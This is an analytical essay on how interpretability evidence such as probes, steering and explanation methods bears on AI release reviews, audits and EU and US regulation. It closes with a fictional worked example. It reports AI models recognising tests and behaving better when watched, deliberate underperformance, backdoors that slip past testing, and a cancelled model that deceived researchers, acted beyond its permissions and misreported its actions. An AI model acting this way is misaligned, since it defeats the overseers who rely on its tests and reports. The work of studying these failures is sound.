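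Steering could help show whether training or evaluation awareness explains the newer models' better behaviour. Researchers could run the institute's scenarios on Mythos 5 and the newer models, with and without steering to suppress evaluation awareness. If this steering made the newer models as aggressive as Mythos 5, but equally strong steering in random directions did not, awareness would be the likelier explanation. If they continued to behave well, that would be evidence for training, though the steering might have failed to remove their awareness. To rule that out, the researchers would need another sign that the steering had worked, such as a model treating an obviously artificial scenario as real.

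Steering avoids one weakness that CHIVE exposed in activation readings, because it directly measures the effect of an internal state. The researchers still have to show that they changed the state they meant to change.

Anthropic's newest system cards seem less informative about how much test awareness changes behaviour than the card for Sonnet 4.5, which gave a rough estimate. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 came with little or no such estimate, as cheema complained, so a reviewer has reason to doubt the behavioural tests but can't use the figure to correct their results.

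Interpretability evidence is hardly relevant to some release decisions. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic explains that the model has safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because it is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. The choice of safeguards depended on what the model could do, so a reviewer would need evidence from its internals only if there were reason to suspect that it had deliberately underperformed on the tests.

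### When bad behaviour is enough to stop a release

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a reviewer may need little information to refuse a release. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 and cancelled the launch in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal testing, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, named two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other tested whether it reported its actions accurately.

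Both evaluations measured behaviour. Researchers can detect an unauthorised action by comparing what the model did against its instructions, and a false report by comparing what it did against what it wrote. OpenAI may also have examined the model's internals, but the reasons given in public are sufficient without them, so there is no public evidence that interpretability affected the decision.

Evaluation awareness makes good test results hard to trust, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. It is much less of a problem when a model fails. If a model deceives researchers even though it may suspect it is being tested, they have a strong reason not to release it. Evidence from a model's internals is therefore more likely to affect the decision when the behavioural results are good. It could also help a developer that has decided to hold a model find out whether the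 model understood that it was breaking the rules, but that would inform how to fix the model rather than whether to release it.

Google offers a less direct comparison. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise with Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The exercise assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, not whether to release a particular model, and METR had access to the models' raw written reasoning. The Google DeepMind probes described earlier do use activations, but they monitor requests to Gemini once it is in use. A Gemini release reviewer could count them as a safeguard against misuse, which is different from using them as evidence that the model is well aligned.

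### Deciding in advance what would stop a release

In none of these cases did evidence from a model's internals clearly change a release decision. It may still have happened, because developers publish system cards for the models they release, and the public seldom learns why they abandoned a model or delayed it by a month. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception because its cancellation became news.

Even for published models, the removal test often requires guesswork, because developers do not explain what their conclusions depend on. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. It is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. METR similarly complained that Anthropic never specified, even roughly, how often or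 in what way Opus 4.6 would have to misbehave before the company considered dangerous goals a possibility.

A developer could fix this by writing down a threshold before running the steered tests. For Sonnet 4.5, a simple rule would have been to postpone the release if steering raised the rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's. Outsiders could then have seen that the result could have changed the decision, even though it did not. The developer would also have to choose the steering directions, steering strength and controls in advance, because otherwise it could pass its own test by steering too weakly.

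The rule would need many more prompts than Anthropic used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 9% and 11% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,500 prompts for each model. With 100 prompts, they could reliably detect only a much larger difference, such as between a few percent and 40%. A reviewer should be suspicious if a card calls a steered model safer than its predecessor based on two or three fewer misaligned actions.

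Using the previous model as the threshold also assumes that its level of risk was acceptable. This assumption may be reasonable if people have used the previous model widely for months without serious harm, which was part of METR's reason for accepting the risk from Opus 4.6. It is less reasonable if the new model is much more capable, because the same rate of misaligned actions could do far more damage.

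## Regulators and courts deciding whether a system complies

Regulators and courts apply the law, so an interpretability result matters to them only if it bears on a legal requirement. Laws on AI lead to four kinds of decision: whether a person received an adequate explanation, whether a product may go on sale, whether a developer met its duties to manage risk, and whether to investigate or penalise a company. The rules in the table require reasons, documents or tests. None requires a company to explain the mechanism inside its model, although European officials can now demand enough access to the model to look for that mechanism.

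| Rule | What it asks for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Nominally applies since August 2026, but relies on a classification that starts in December 2027 |
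| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions, accuracy figures and the means for people to oversee the system | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Documentation and, for the riskiest models, testing and risk reduction | Apply since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| US Regulation B | Specific reasons for refusing credit | In force |
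| US guidance on software for clinicians | A basis for each recommendation that a clinician can review | Current, but not binding |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports on new models and reports of incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same as California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Whether a person received an adequate explanation

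The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. But her credit score was good, according to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing this ruling asked the EU Court of Justice what the agency had to do in practice.

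The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. One appropriate way may be to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise or intelligible explanation. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

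A counterfactual explanation fits this judgment best because it gives this kind of information. LIME may not satisfy the words "actually applied", because its weighted sum only approximates the model. If the approximation is poor, a lender relying on it has described a procedure it didn't use.

The GDPR provision concerns decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person is involved. It entitles the affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). A bank could probably comply by explaining which facts lowered the system's score, how much weight its loan officer gave that score and what else the officer considered.

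Probably no one can use this right yet. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. The amendments also exempt high-risk systems on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, a private lender that keeps an old system unchanged may never have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation.

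American lenders have a more modest duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require them to give specific reasons for refusing credit. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US consumer finance regulator confirmed in a 2022 circular that this duty also applied to black-box algorithms, then withdrew the circular. The withdrawal did not repeal the duty. According to the regulation's official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason.

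### One refusal, explained in different ways

Suppose a neural network automatically refuses a loan to a woman in an EU country. For applicants like her, the network behaves like a scorecard with three factors. Each extra €1,000 of yearly income adds 5 points, each €1,000 of debt subtracts 10, and each year at the same address adds 10. An applicant needs 600 points, and she has 520.

For a model that adds up points for each factor, a standard SHAP value is the applicant's points for a factor minus a reference group's average points for it. The table shows how many points she falls below the averages of two such groups. The last column gives three counterfactuals, each of which would have added the missing 80 points by itself.

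| Factor | Her figure | Points below the average of all applicants | Points below the average of people who only just passed | Change that would have secured the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | €30,000 | 50 | 15 | €16,000 more |
| Debts | €12,000 | 25 | 35 | €8,000 less |
| Time at address | 1 year | 15 | 30 | 8 years longer |

If the lender compares her with all applicants, income ranks first by SHAP value, then debts, then time at her address. She learns what counted against her but not what to do about it. The counterfactual about debts is more useful because she may be able to repay €8,000. It also helps her challenge the decision. If she owes €4,000 and the lender's records are wrong, she can see that the error caused the refusal. The lender should add that the figures hold only for the current model, since an update could change the result before she applies again.

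A circuit diagram of the network's internal steps would help her no more than the algorithm that the Court of Justice considered insufficient.

A regulator checking for discrimination cannot establish how the lender treats a group from an explanation of a single refusal. Suppose applicants from an ethnic minority have lived at their current address for two years less, on average, than other applicants. Time at address then lowers their scores by an average of 20 points, enough to turn many narrow passes into refusals. Yet it comes last in this woman's SHAP ranking. The regulator needs refusal rates for each group and the results of rerunning the applications without that factor. It would also want to know how much worse the model predicts default without it, since that is the lender's likely justification for using it.

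New York City's Local Law 144 requires this kind of evidence by barring employers from using an automated hiring tool without a recent bias audit and a public summary of the results. Konrad and colleagues point out that such an audit can reveal a disparity between groups without giving a rejected candidate any real way to challenge the decision. Statistics about groups and explanations for individuals therefore can't replace each other.

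The circuit diagram might help the discrimination regulator if removing a suspicious factor made no difference. The network could be inferring ethnicity from a combination of other data, and the diagram might show an internal feature that tracks ethnicity. Suppressing that feature and rescoring the applications would show whether the feature affected the results. The regulator would still rely on the refusal rates to establish the disadvantage, but the diagram could help it decide what the lender must change.

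A court deciding whether the woman received an adequate explanation needs to know whether it was intelligible and true. The court can test the counterfactual by having an expert enter €4,000 of debts and see whether the network approves the loan. The SHAP ranking is harder to test because the expert has to know which reference group the lender used. If the lender denied using a piece of data, an expert could usually check the denial without a circuit diagram, by changing that item and rerunning the model.

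### When two explanation methods disagree

The two SHAP columns give different reasons for the same refusal. A lender that had to name two main reasons would name income and debts after comparing her with all applicants, but debts and time at address after comparing her with people who only just passed. Both answers are correct, because income most distinguishes her from the average applicant, while debts most distinguish her from people who narrowly got a loan. The commentary on Regulation B allows both comparisons, so an American lender could lawfully send a notice giving either pair of reasons.

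The choice of reference group matters most to the regulator. A lender that wanted to avoid scrutiny of time at address could compare applicants with the whole pool, which in cases like this one would remove that factor from the notice. A regulator that relies on notices to decide whom to investigate should therefore specify the reference group itself.

Versions of SHAP can also disagree about factors the model ignores. One version changes each factor independently of the others. Another accounts for how factors tend to occur together, so it can give some credit to an ignored factor that predicts the ones the model uses. An applicant shown the second version's results could wrongly conclude that the lender used data that had no effect on her score. The same results might help the regulator notice that ethnicity predicts scores, although comparing scores across groups would show that more directly.

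Disagreements about what the model does are easier to resolve. If LIME indicates that a longer stay at the applicant's address would have lowered her score, and SHAP indicates the opposite, an expert can rerun the application with a longer stay. The official then doesn't have to decide which method is more trustworthy in general. The court doesn't need to resolve a disagreement over which factor ranks first if the debt record was wrong and the corrected application passes, because it can rule for the applicant either way.

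### Explanations chosen to please the regulator

A company that can choose among explanation methods can submit the most flattering result. Suppose a lender's model discriminates, and each of five methods has an 80% chance of revealing it. If the regulator names one method in advance, the lender has a 20% chance of a clean result. If the lender can try all five and submit the best result, and the methods fail independently, its chance rises to 67%.

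A clean result is much less informative if the lender selected it than if it came from a method the regulator named. Suppose 10% of lenders discriminate, and each method wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. A clean result from the regulator's method lowers the chance that a lender discriminates from 10% to 2.4%, while one the lender selected lowers it only to about 7%. In practice the methods would tend to miss the same models, so the difference would be smaller, but the regulator could not easily tell by how much.

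A dishonest lender could also design its system to give these methods misleading results. LIME and SHAP test a system with altered applications, many of which describe people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years at one address. A system that detected such applications could score them by a non-discriminatory rule and use a discriminatory one for real customers. Refusal rates among real applicants are much harder to fake, which is another reason for the regulator to start with them.

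Penalties for false information only partly solve this problem. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the AI Act, can fine companies that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But a SHAP ranking computed against an unusual reference group is arithmetically correct, and the AI Office might struggle to prove that the company chose that group to mislead.

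### Whether a product may go on sale

The AI Act will require providers to show that a high-risk system meets a list of requirements before they sell it. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Most of the article concerns the instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider could meet much of Article 13 with good test results and a clear manual.

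The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system in use be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Interpretation tools appear only as an example of something to take into account. The same paragraph requires that overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. An explanation could help overseers interpret the output but also make them rely on it too much. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review experiment, highlighted words made people more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers. A provider who wants evidence of compliance with Article 14 should test whether overseers catch more errors with the explanation than without it.

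Neither article explicitly requires such a test, so providers could produce explanations only to complete the paperwork. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to Article 13, maps explainability techniques to four of the article's provisions. A provider could add a heatmap to its product and cite it under all four, even if nobody had checked whether the heatmap improved a decision.

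Providers have time to improve because the European Parliament and Council delayed both articles. The start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The two institutions attributed the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The standards could still specify what evidence of interpretability, if any, a provider should supply.

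An explanation can affect whether medical software needs approval in the United States. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Food and Drug Administration guidance asks whether clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. An explanation that lists the patient's symptoms and the relevant treatment guideline could satisfy this because the clinician can check both, but a diagram of the model's activations probably couldn't.

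A language model could also write a convincing medical argument that had little to do with how it reached its recommendation. Konrad and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models often failed to mention hints they had used. This may be less of a problem for the FDA's purpose, because a clinician who checks the argument against the patient's records can judge whether the recommendation is sound. The risk is greater if the clinician has no time to check and trusts the argument because it is well written.

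### Whether a developer met its risk duties

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude and Gemini. All providers of these models must document how they built and tested them, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and evaluate the models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. These duties began on 2 August 2025. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

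The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for these providers in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security calls for a risk framework, up-to-date evaluations and a report on each model. Under the chapter, a provider may use interpretability in an evaluation, but its compliance doesn't depend on explaining the model's internals. The European Parliament and Council note that providers can use such codes to help show compliance, but that following one does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

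The most useful interpretability output for these duties may be one that helps correct a test result, like the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such an experiment would give the AI Office a reason to accept a provider's tests or ask for better ones, which a catalogue of the model's features would not.

California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when releasing a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law explicitly requires developers to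 examine activations.

Interpretability could still affect whether a Californian developer has to report an incident. Reportable incidents include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Whether the model deceived its developer or made an honest mistake may depend partly on what it recognised at the time. But Anthropic's study of the Mythos 5 incident suggests that activations may not be enough to tell which happened, and a developer in doubt can report what the model did.

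SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer's researchers found signs of a dangerous hidden goal and the developer then published an unqualified assurance, the finding could become evidence against the developer. A developer that never looked would have no such finding to disclose. The law could therefore slightly discourage the research most useful to the state, unless regulators also ask what a developer did to look for hidden goals.

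### Whether to investigate or penalise

Opening an investigation takes less evidence than imposing a penalty, so an interpretability result can justify an investigation without justifying a penalty. In the release example, an alarm from detector A raised the chance of a defect from 10% to 47%. A regulator could reasonably investigate a company at 47%, but few courts would uphold a fine based on a finding that was more likely wrong than right. A description from a natural-language autoencoder is likewise better as a reason to ask questions than as proof.

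European officials have had powers to follow up such leads since 2 August 2026, when enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models began, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* identifies access to the model itself, including source code, as the most significant part of this power.

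Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include model weights, the hosting infrastructure and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model runs. That should be enough for probes and steering. The Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider can't learn which prompts the officials are using and train the model to handle them.

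These rules remove a legal obstacle for the Commission, since the models that raise the greatest safety concerns are often proprietary. Practical obstacles remain. Orgad and colleagues point out that using interpretability methods takes deep knowledge of model internals and specialised software, which people outside the field often lack. A regulator may also lack the computing power to train its own tools for a very large model, and would then depend on the tools of the company it is investigating.

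The Commission can appoint independent experts to supply the missing knowledge. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but many people who know how to examine a leading model have worked for a developer or tested models under contract to one. The Commission may therefore be unable to find experts who have both recent experience and no recent ties to developers.

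National authorities are further behind. When FPF reviewed progress in mid-2026, about a year after the deadline, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the contact points that the AI Act requires. Three other countries' notifications awaited final national decisions. Authorities that have not yet hired staff are unlikely to question technical choices such as the reference group a lender uses for SHAP.

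The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office similar powers over AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can order the developer to provide access to the system and explain it, and can question staff during an inspection. Staff could explain a design choice or a training objective much more reliably than a model's activations, and an inspector may learn more from those explanations.

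Before fining a provider of a general-purpose model, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days to reply. The provider's outside experts can examine the Commission's file. They would challenge a conclusion that rested on one feature's label, probably successfully unless the Commission had confirmed it by changing an input or steering the model. If the danger is urgent, the Commission can act sooner on initial evidence that the provider broke the rules, and can even keep a model off the market.

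### Whether the law should demand more

Konrad and colleagues accept that evidence about a system's mechanisms can be relevant to deployment, which they call the open-box principle, but they object to making it the deciding condition. They use the term "open-box fallacy" for the view that high-risk AI should stay out of use until someone can explain its internals. An explanation of how a system works doesn't establish that its use is suitably limited, that anyone will notice when it goes wrong, or that somebody is responsible.

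They argue first that AI abilities are uneven, so approval should cover a particular use rather than a model in general. In one experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex problem consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. They also argue that society has long trusted experts whose thinking it can't inspect. Surgeons, for example, don't need a theory of their own cognition to get a licence. Hospitals and regulators rely on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, legal liability and the power to withdraw the licence.

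Konrad and colleagues would judge each use of AI on six requirements: a defined scope, checkable outputs, monitoring, a responsible party, a way to appeal and a way to withdraw approval. Each scores 1 if it is present and adequately documented and 0 otherwise, and the overall result is the lowest score:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

A single zero blocks approval, so a company can't make up for poor monitoring with an excellent explanation. In an illustrative rating of American rules, credit rules score well on accountability and appeals but lowest on monitoring. Refused applicants receive reasons, but the public usually can't find out whether a lender's model has become less accurate or how often appeals succeed. Medicine is also weak on monitoring. A review that the paper cites found that the documents for only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI devices included a prospective study of performance after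 sale.

This argument is convincing for lending. The refused applicant, the discrimination regulator and the court could all answer most of their questions by changing inputs and comparing outcomes. A lender's mistakes are also frequent enough for monitoring to catch and reversible enough to correct afterwards. The regulator would learn more from monthly refusal rates than from a diagram of the model's circuits.

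The paper's evidence from a clinical experiment by Basu and colleagues is weaker than it looks. Researchers could detect information about hazards inside a model 53 percentage points better than the model's answers reflected it. Konrad and colleagues conclude that understanding a model does not give control over it. But a regulator deciding whether to approve a system doesn't have to correct the model, and has a reason to read its activations if they reveal hazards that its answers omit.

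Orgad and colleagues give the main reply to the open-box argument. They doubt that black-box tests alone can rule out a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. If 3,000 test prompts produce no failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 similar prompts. That estimate doesn't cover a trigger that is absent from the tests. Orgad and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully establish a model's goals without interpretability.

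Konrad and colleagues concede that inspecting a model's mechanisms is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive goals, and that evidence from such inspection is necessary where it is the only reliable signal. Yet their six requirements don't include this evidence. A model with a backdoor could have a narrow scope, checkable outputs, a responsible owner and good monitoring, and score 1 on all six requirements until somebody used the trigger. The comparison with surgeons fails here because a surgeon who harms one patient can lose their licence before harming many more. If a model could cause a catastrophe the first time it misbehaved, monitoring would detect the problem too late for withdrawing the model to prevent the harm.

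It may be too early for the law to require proof from a model's internals. Inspection can miss a hidden behaviour, as testing can, and nobody knows how often current methods would find one that arose without anyone planting it. A regulator that demanded a clean interpretability report could not calculate how much the report reduced the risk, and companies would learn to produce clean reports. For models that could do severe harm in a single failure, the regulator could instead require developers to preserve the weights, training records and transcripts an inspector would need, and to report the detection rates of any method they cite as evidence of safety.

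## A worked example of one finding reported to four overseers

One interpretability result may reach a developer, an auditor, a release reviewer and a regulator, and each needs a different report of it. This example is fictional, including the developer, the model and every figure about them.

The developer runs a new language model through 1,000 safety tests, 100 in each of ten scenarios, and the model misbehaves in 2. It rarely mentions being tested, but a probe flags unstated evaluation awareness in 300 runs. The interpretability team repeats the tests while steering the model away from the probe's "being tested" direction, and the model misbehaves in 15. As a control, the team runs them again while steering equally strongly in a random direction, and the model misbehaves in 12.

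### What the numbers support

The number of misbehaving runs rose from 2 to 15 with steering. If steering made no difference, each of these 17 runs would be equally likely to come from either set, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time. Steering therefore almost certainly made the model misbehave more.

The team can't attribute the rise to reduced awareness. The random direction, which had no known connection with tests, also raised the count, from 2 to 12, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 about 70% of the time. Any push of that strength may disrupt the model. When Anthropic steered a model with 29 different features, the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell more steeply once the steering went beyond a moderate strength.

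The figures also don't show that awareness has no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two steered sets extends from 7 fewer misbehaving runs per thousand to 13 more, and 13 would account for the whole rise from 2 to 15. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 1.5% and 1.2%, the team would need about 23,000 runs in each set, and more if the runs were near-copies. The tests that Anthropic distrusted for Claude Haiku 4.5, in the passage Willison quotes, were many similar variants of only three core scenarios.

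The UK AI Security Institute seems to have met the same problem in a real experiment on the open model GLM-5. Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, describes a control direction built from two sentences about putting a book on a top or bottom shelf. This direction changed the blackmail rate about as much as one built to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" often made the model state that it was in a test, and it did not blackmail anyone. The institute's researchers still thought that Anthropic's steering experiments had probably revealed real gaming of tests, but they wanted more work before relying on those experiments.

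The 300 flags need a correction for the probe's own errors. If the probe flags a share *r* of all runs, catches a share *c* of the runs with real awareness and falsely flags a share *f* of the rest, then:

true share = (r − f) / (c − f)

The team finds that the probe flags 10% of real users' requests in the same formats as the tests. With *r* at 30% and *f* at 10%, the true share is 22% if the probe catches every case, 29% if it catches 80% and 50% if it catches half. Nobody knows which is right, because there are no labels for awareness the model doesn't state. Donnelly and colleagues specially trained a model to provide such labels, but the best of ten probes on it had a median AUROC of only 0.66.

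*f* may look far too low if the real requests don't share the tests' format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, training a probe on examples that separated format from purpose cut its false-alarm rate on reformatted user requests from 94.5% to 7.2%. If *f* were 25% in the fictional example, the minimum true share would fall from 22% to about 7%.

The flags are also concentrated in three scenarios, where 240 runs (80%) were flagged. In the other seven, 60 runs (about 9%) were flagged, which false alarms alone could explain. The finding therefore gives good reason to suspect those three scenarios, and it shows that strong steering makes this model behave worse for reasons nobody has yet identified. It does not support the broader claim that "the model knows when it is being tested".

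### What a report should contain

Safety engineers already have a way to record doubts alongside a result. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a notation for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The notation separates claims, the arguments for them and the evidence, and adds "defeaters", or reasons for doubt.

A defeater can contradict a claim directly, as a record of frequent misbehaviour in real use would contradict a claim that the model is safe. It can weaken the evidence, as the probe's sensitivity to format does. It can also break the inference from the evidence to the claim. Given the 12 runs with a random direction, for example, the count of 15 is still accurate but no longer shows that awareness was responsible.

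A safety case can leave out the decision its reader has to make. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance for safety-critical systems, Ward asks what needs explaining, when and to whom. Orgad and colleagues' companion guide, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), adds a checklist for naming an audience and an action, but not a threshold. A report for an overseer can cover all of this in six lines: the decision, the claim, the error rates, what easier-to-get evidence showed, the threshold for acting, and the action to take on each side of that threshold.

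### The developer's report

- Decision: which scenarios to rewrite before the next round of tests.
- Claim: the model probably recognises three of the ten as tests.
- Error rates: the probe flags 80% of runs in those three and 10% of real requests in the same formats. Its miss rate is unknown.
- Cheaper evidence: when asked after each run, the model identified two of the three scenarios as tests.
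- Threshold: a flag rate 30 percentage points above the rate for real requests.
- Action: rewrite any scenario above the threshold and keep the rest.

The probe changes one thing here. Without it, the developer would have rewritten two scenarios instead of three.

The finding doesn't show what to rewrite. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open models, found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked. Removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated the awareness. So adding convincing email headers to an implausible task might not reduce awareness at all. More realistic tests are possible in at least some settings. Souly and colleagues built a set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use.

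### The auditor's report

- Decision: whether to accept the developer's explanation that awareness was suppressing misbehaviour, or to demand another experiment.
- Claim: steering increased misbehaviour, but the cause is unknown.
- Error rates: the awareness direction led to 15 misbehaving runs and a random one to 12, a difference well within chance.
- Cheaper evidence: 5 of the 15 runs came from the three suspect scenarios, about what chance would produce.
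- Threshold: the awareness direction must cause more misbehaviour than every one of 19 random directions of equal strength.
- Action: if it does, report that awareness affects behaviour. Otherwise, report that the cause is unknown.

The breakdown by scenario is worth requesting first because the runs already exist. Removing awareness should have the largest effect in scenarios where the model has it, so a similar effect across all scenarios would count slightly against the developer's explanation.

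The experiment to demand would use 1,000 runs for each of the 20 directions, all in the three suspect scenarios. If the awareness direction had no special effect, it would rank first among the 20 only 5% of the time. A single random direction is a weak control because some random directions have large effects by chance. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured how well a probe's scores matched what six open models wrote about being tested. They drew ten random directions for each layer and used the best result as their baseline. In four of the six models, the probe's strongest correlation was below that baseline.

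The auditor should also ask how the developer made the control directions. One method reuses the pairs of texts behind the real direction but randomly swaps the two texts in some pairs. With 16 pairs, ten might by chance keep their original order, and the control would point partly along the real direction. *SteerCheck* (2026) measures this leakage, though it doesn't treat leakage alone as proof that the control is invalid. In the example, a leaky control could hide a real effect of awareness by producing some of the same misbehaviour.

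### The release reviewer's report

- Decision: how much weight to give the misbehaviour rate of 2 in 1,000.
- Claim: the 300 runs in the three suspect scenarios are poor evidence of how the model behaves in real use.
- Error rates: both misbehaving runs were among the other 700, where the true rate could be as high as 1.0%. Over all 1,000 runs, the limit is 0.7%.
- Cheaper evidence: the model's own answers would have led the reviewer to discard 200 runs, for a limit of 0.9%.
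- Threshold: a limit of 2%.
- Action: below it, release the model with monitoring. Above it, wait for rewritten tests.

The probe raises the limit from 0.9% to 1.0%, which doesn't affect the release. The reviewer would have to distrust seven of the ten scenarios before the limit passed 2%. A stricter reviewer who thinks the probe misses a lot might distrust that many, and would then have to wait.

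The reviewer should not replace 0.2% with the steered rate of 1.5%, since equally strong steering in a random direction gave 1.2%. The reviewer also should not draw any conclusion from the lack of misbehaviour in the suspect scenarios. If the two cases were spread at random among the 1,000 runs, both would fall in the other seven scenarios 49% of the time.

### The regulator's report

- Decision: whether to ask for more evidence behind the developer's published claim that the risk is "very low".
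- Claim: three of the ten scenarios behind the test results may not represent real use.
- Error rates: the probe's false-alarm rate is about 10% and its miss rate is unknown. The steering result doesn't establish a cause.
- Cheaper evidence: the published report cites the tests and the monitoring of staff use, but not how much the claim depends on each.
- Threshold: whether the developer would still make the claim without the three scenarios.
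- Action: if not, require new evidence or a corrected claim. If so, take no action on this finding.

The regulator can ask that question without the probe's scores, but the finding shows which tests to ask about. A stated risk level rarely makes the answer obvious. One of Anthropic's risk reports rates overall risk as "Very low, but higher than for previous models", and a reader can't trace that rating to a particular test. Cotra thinks companies and evaluators need to publish better evidence before anyone can usefully audit such claims.

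*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that a company should publish evidence about its present and near-future risks, along with the biggest problems in its processes, rather than make a case that it is safe. Such a report would suit this regulator, provided the company also marked the evidence each conclusion depended on.

### A procedure for the team that produces the finding

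1. Name the overseer, the decision, its date and every available action, including doing nothing.
2. Collect the cheap evidence first, and write down what the overseer would do with that alone.
3. Fix the probe's wording and layer, the steering strength, the controls and the number of runs.
4. Measure false alarms and misses on cases with known answers. If there are none, report the rate as unknown.
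5. Fix the threshold from the overseer's payoffs, with the action on each side, and give a dated copy to somebody outside the team.
6. Run the tests and controls, then report all the counts in the six-line form.
7. Record what the overseer did, and compare it with the note from step 2.

Step 5 has to come before step 6 because almost any result can look important afterwards. A team that had already seen 2, 15 and 12 could justify delaying the launch by setting the threshold at double the unsteered rate, or justify going ahead by requiring a significant difference from the random direction, and either rule would sound reasonable.

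The choices in step 3 can matter just as much. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built probes for evaluation awareness from 36 pairs of wordings and applied them to four models of different sizes. Awareness appeared to increase with size for 21 pairs and decrease for 15. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Averaging over many wordings made the scores much more reliable, while adding test items would barely have helped.

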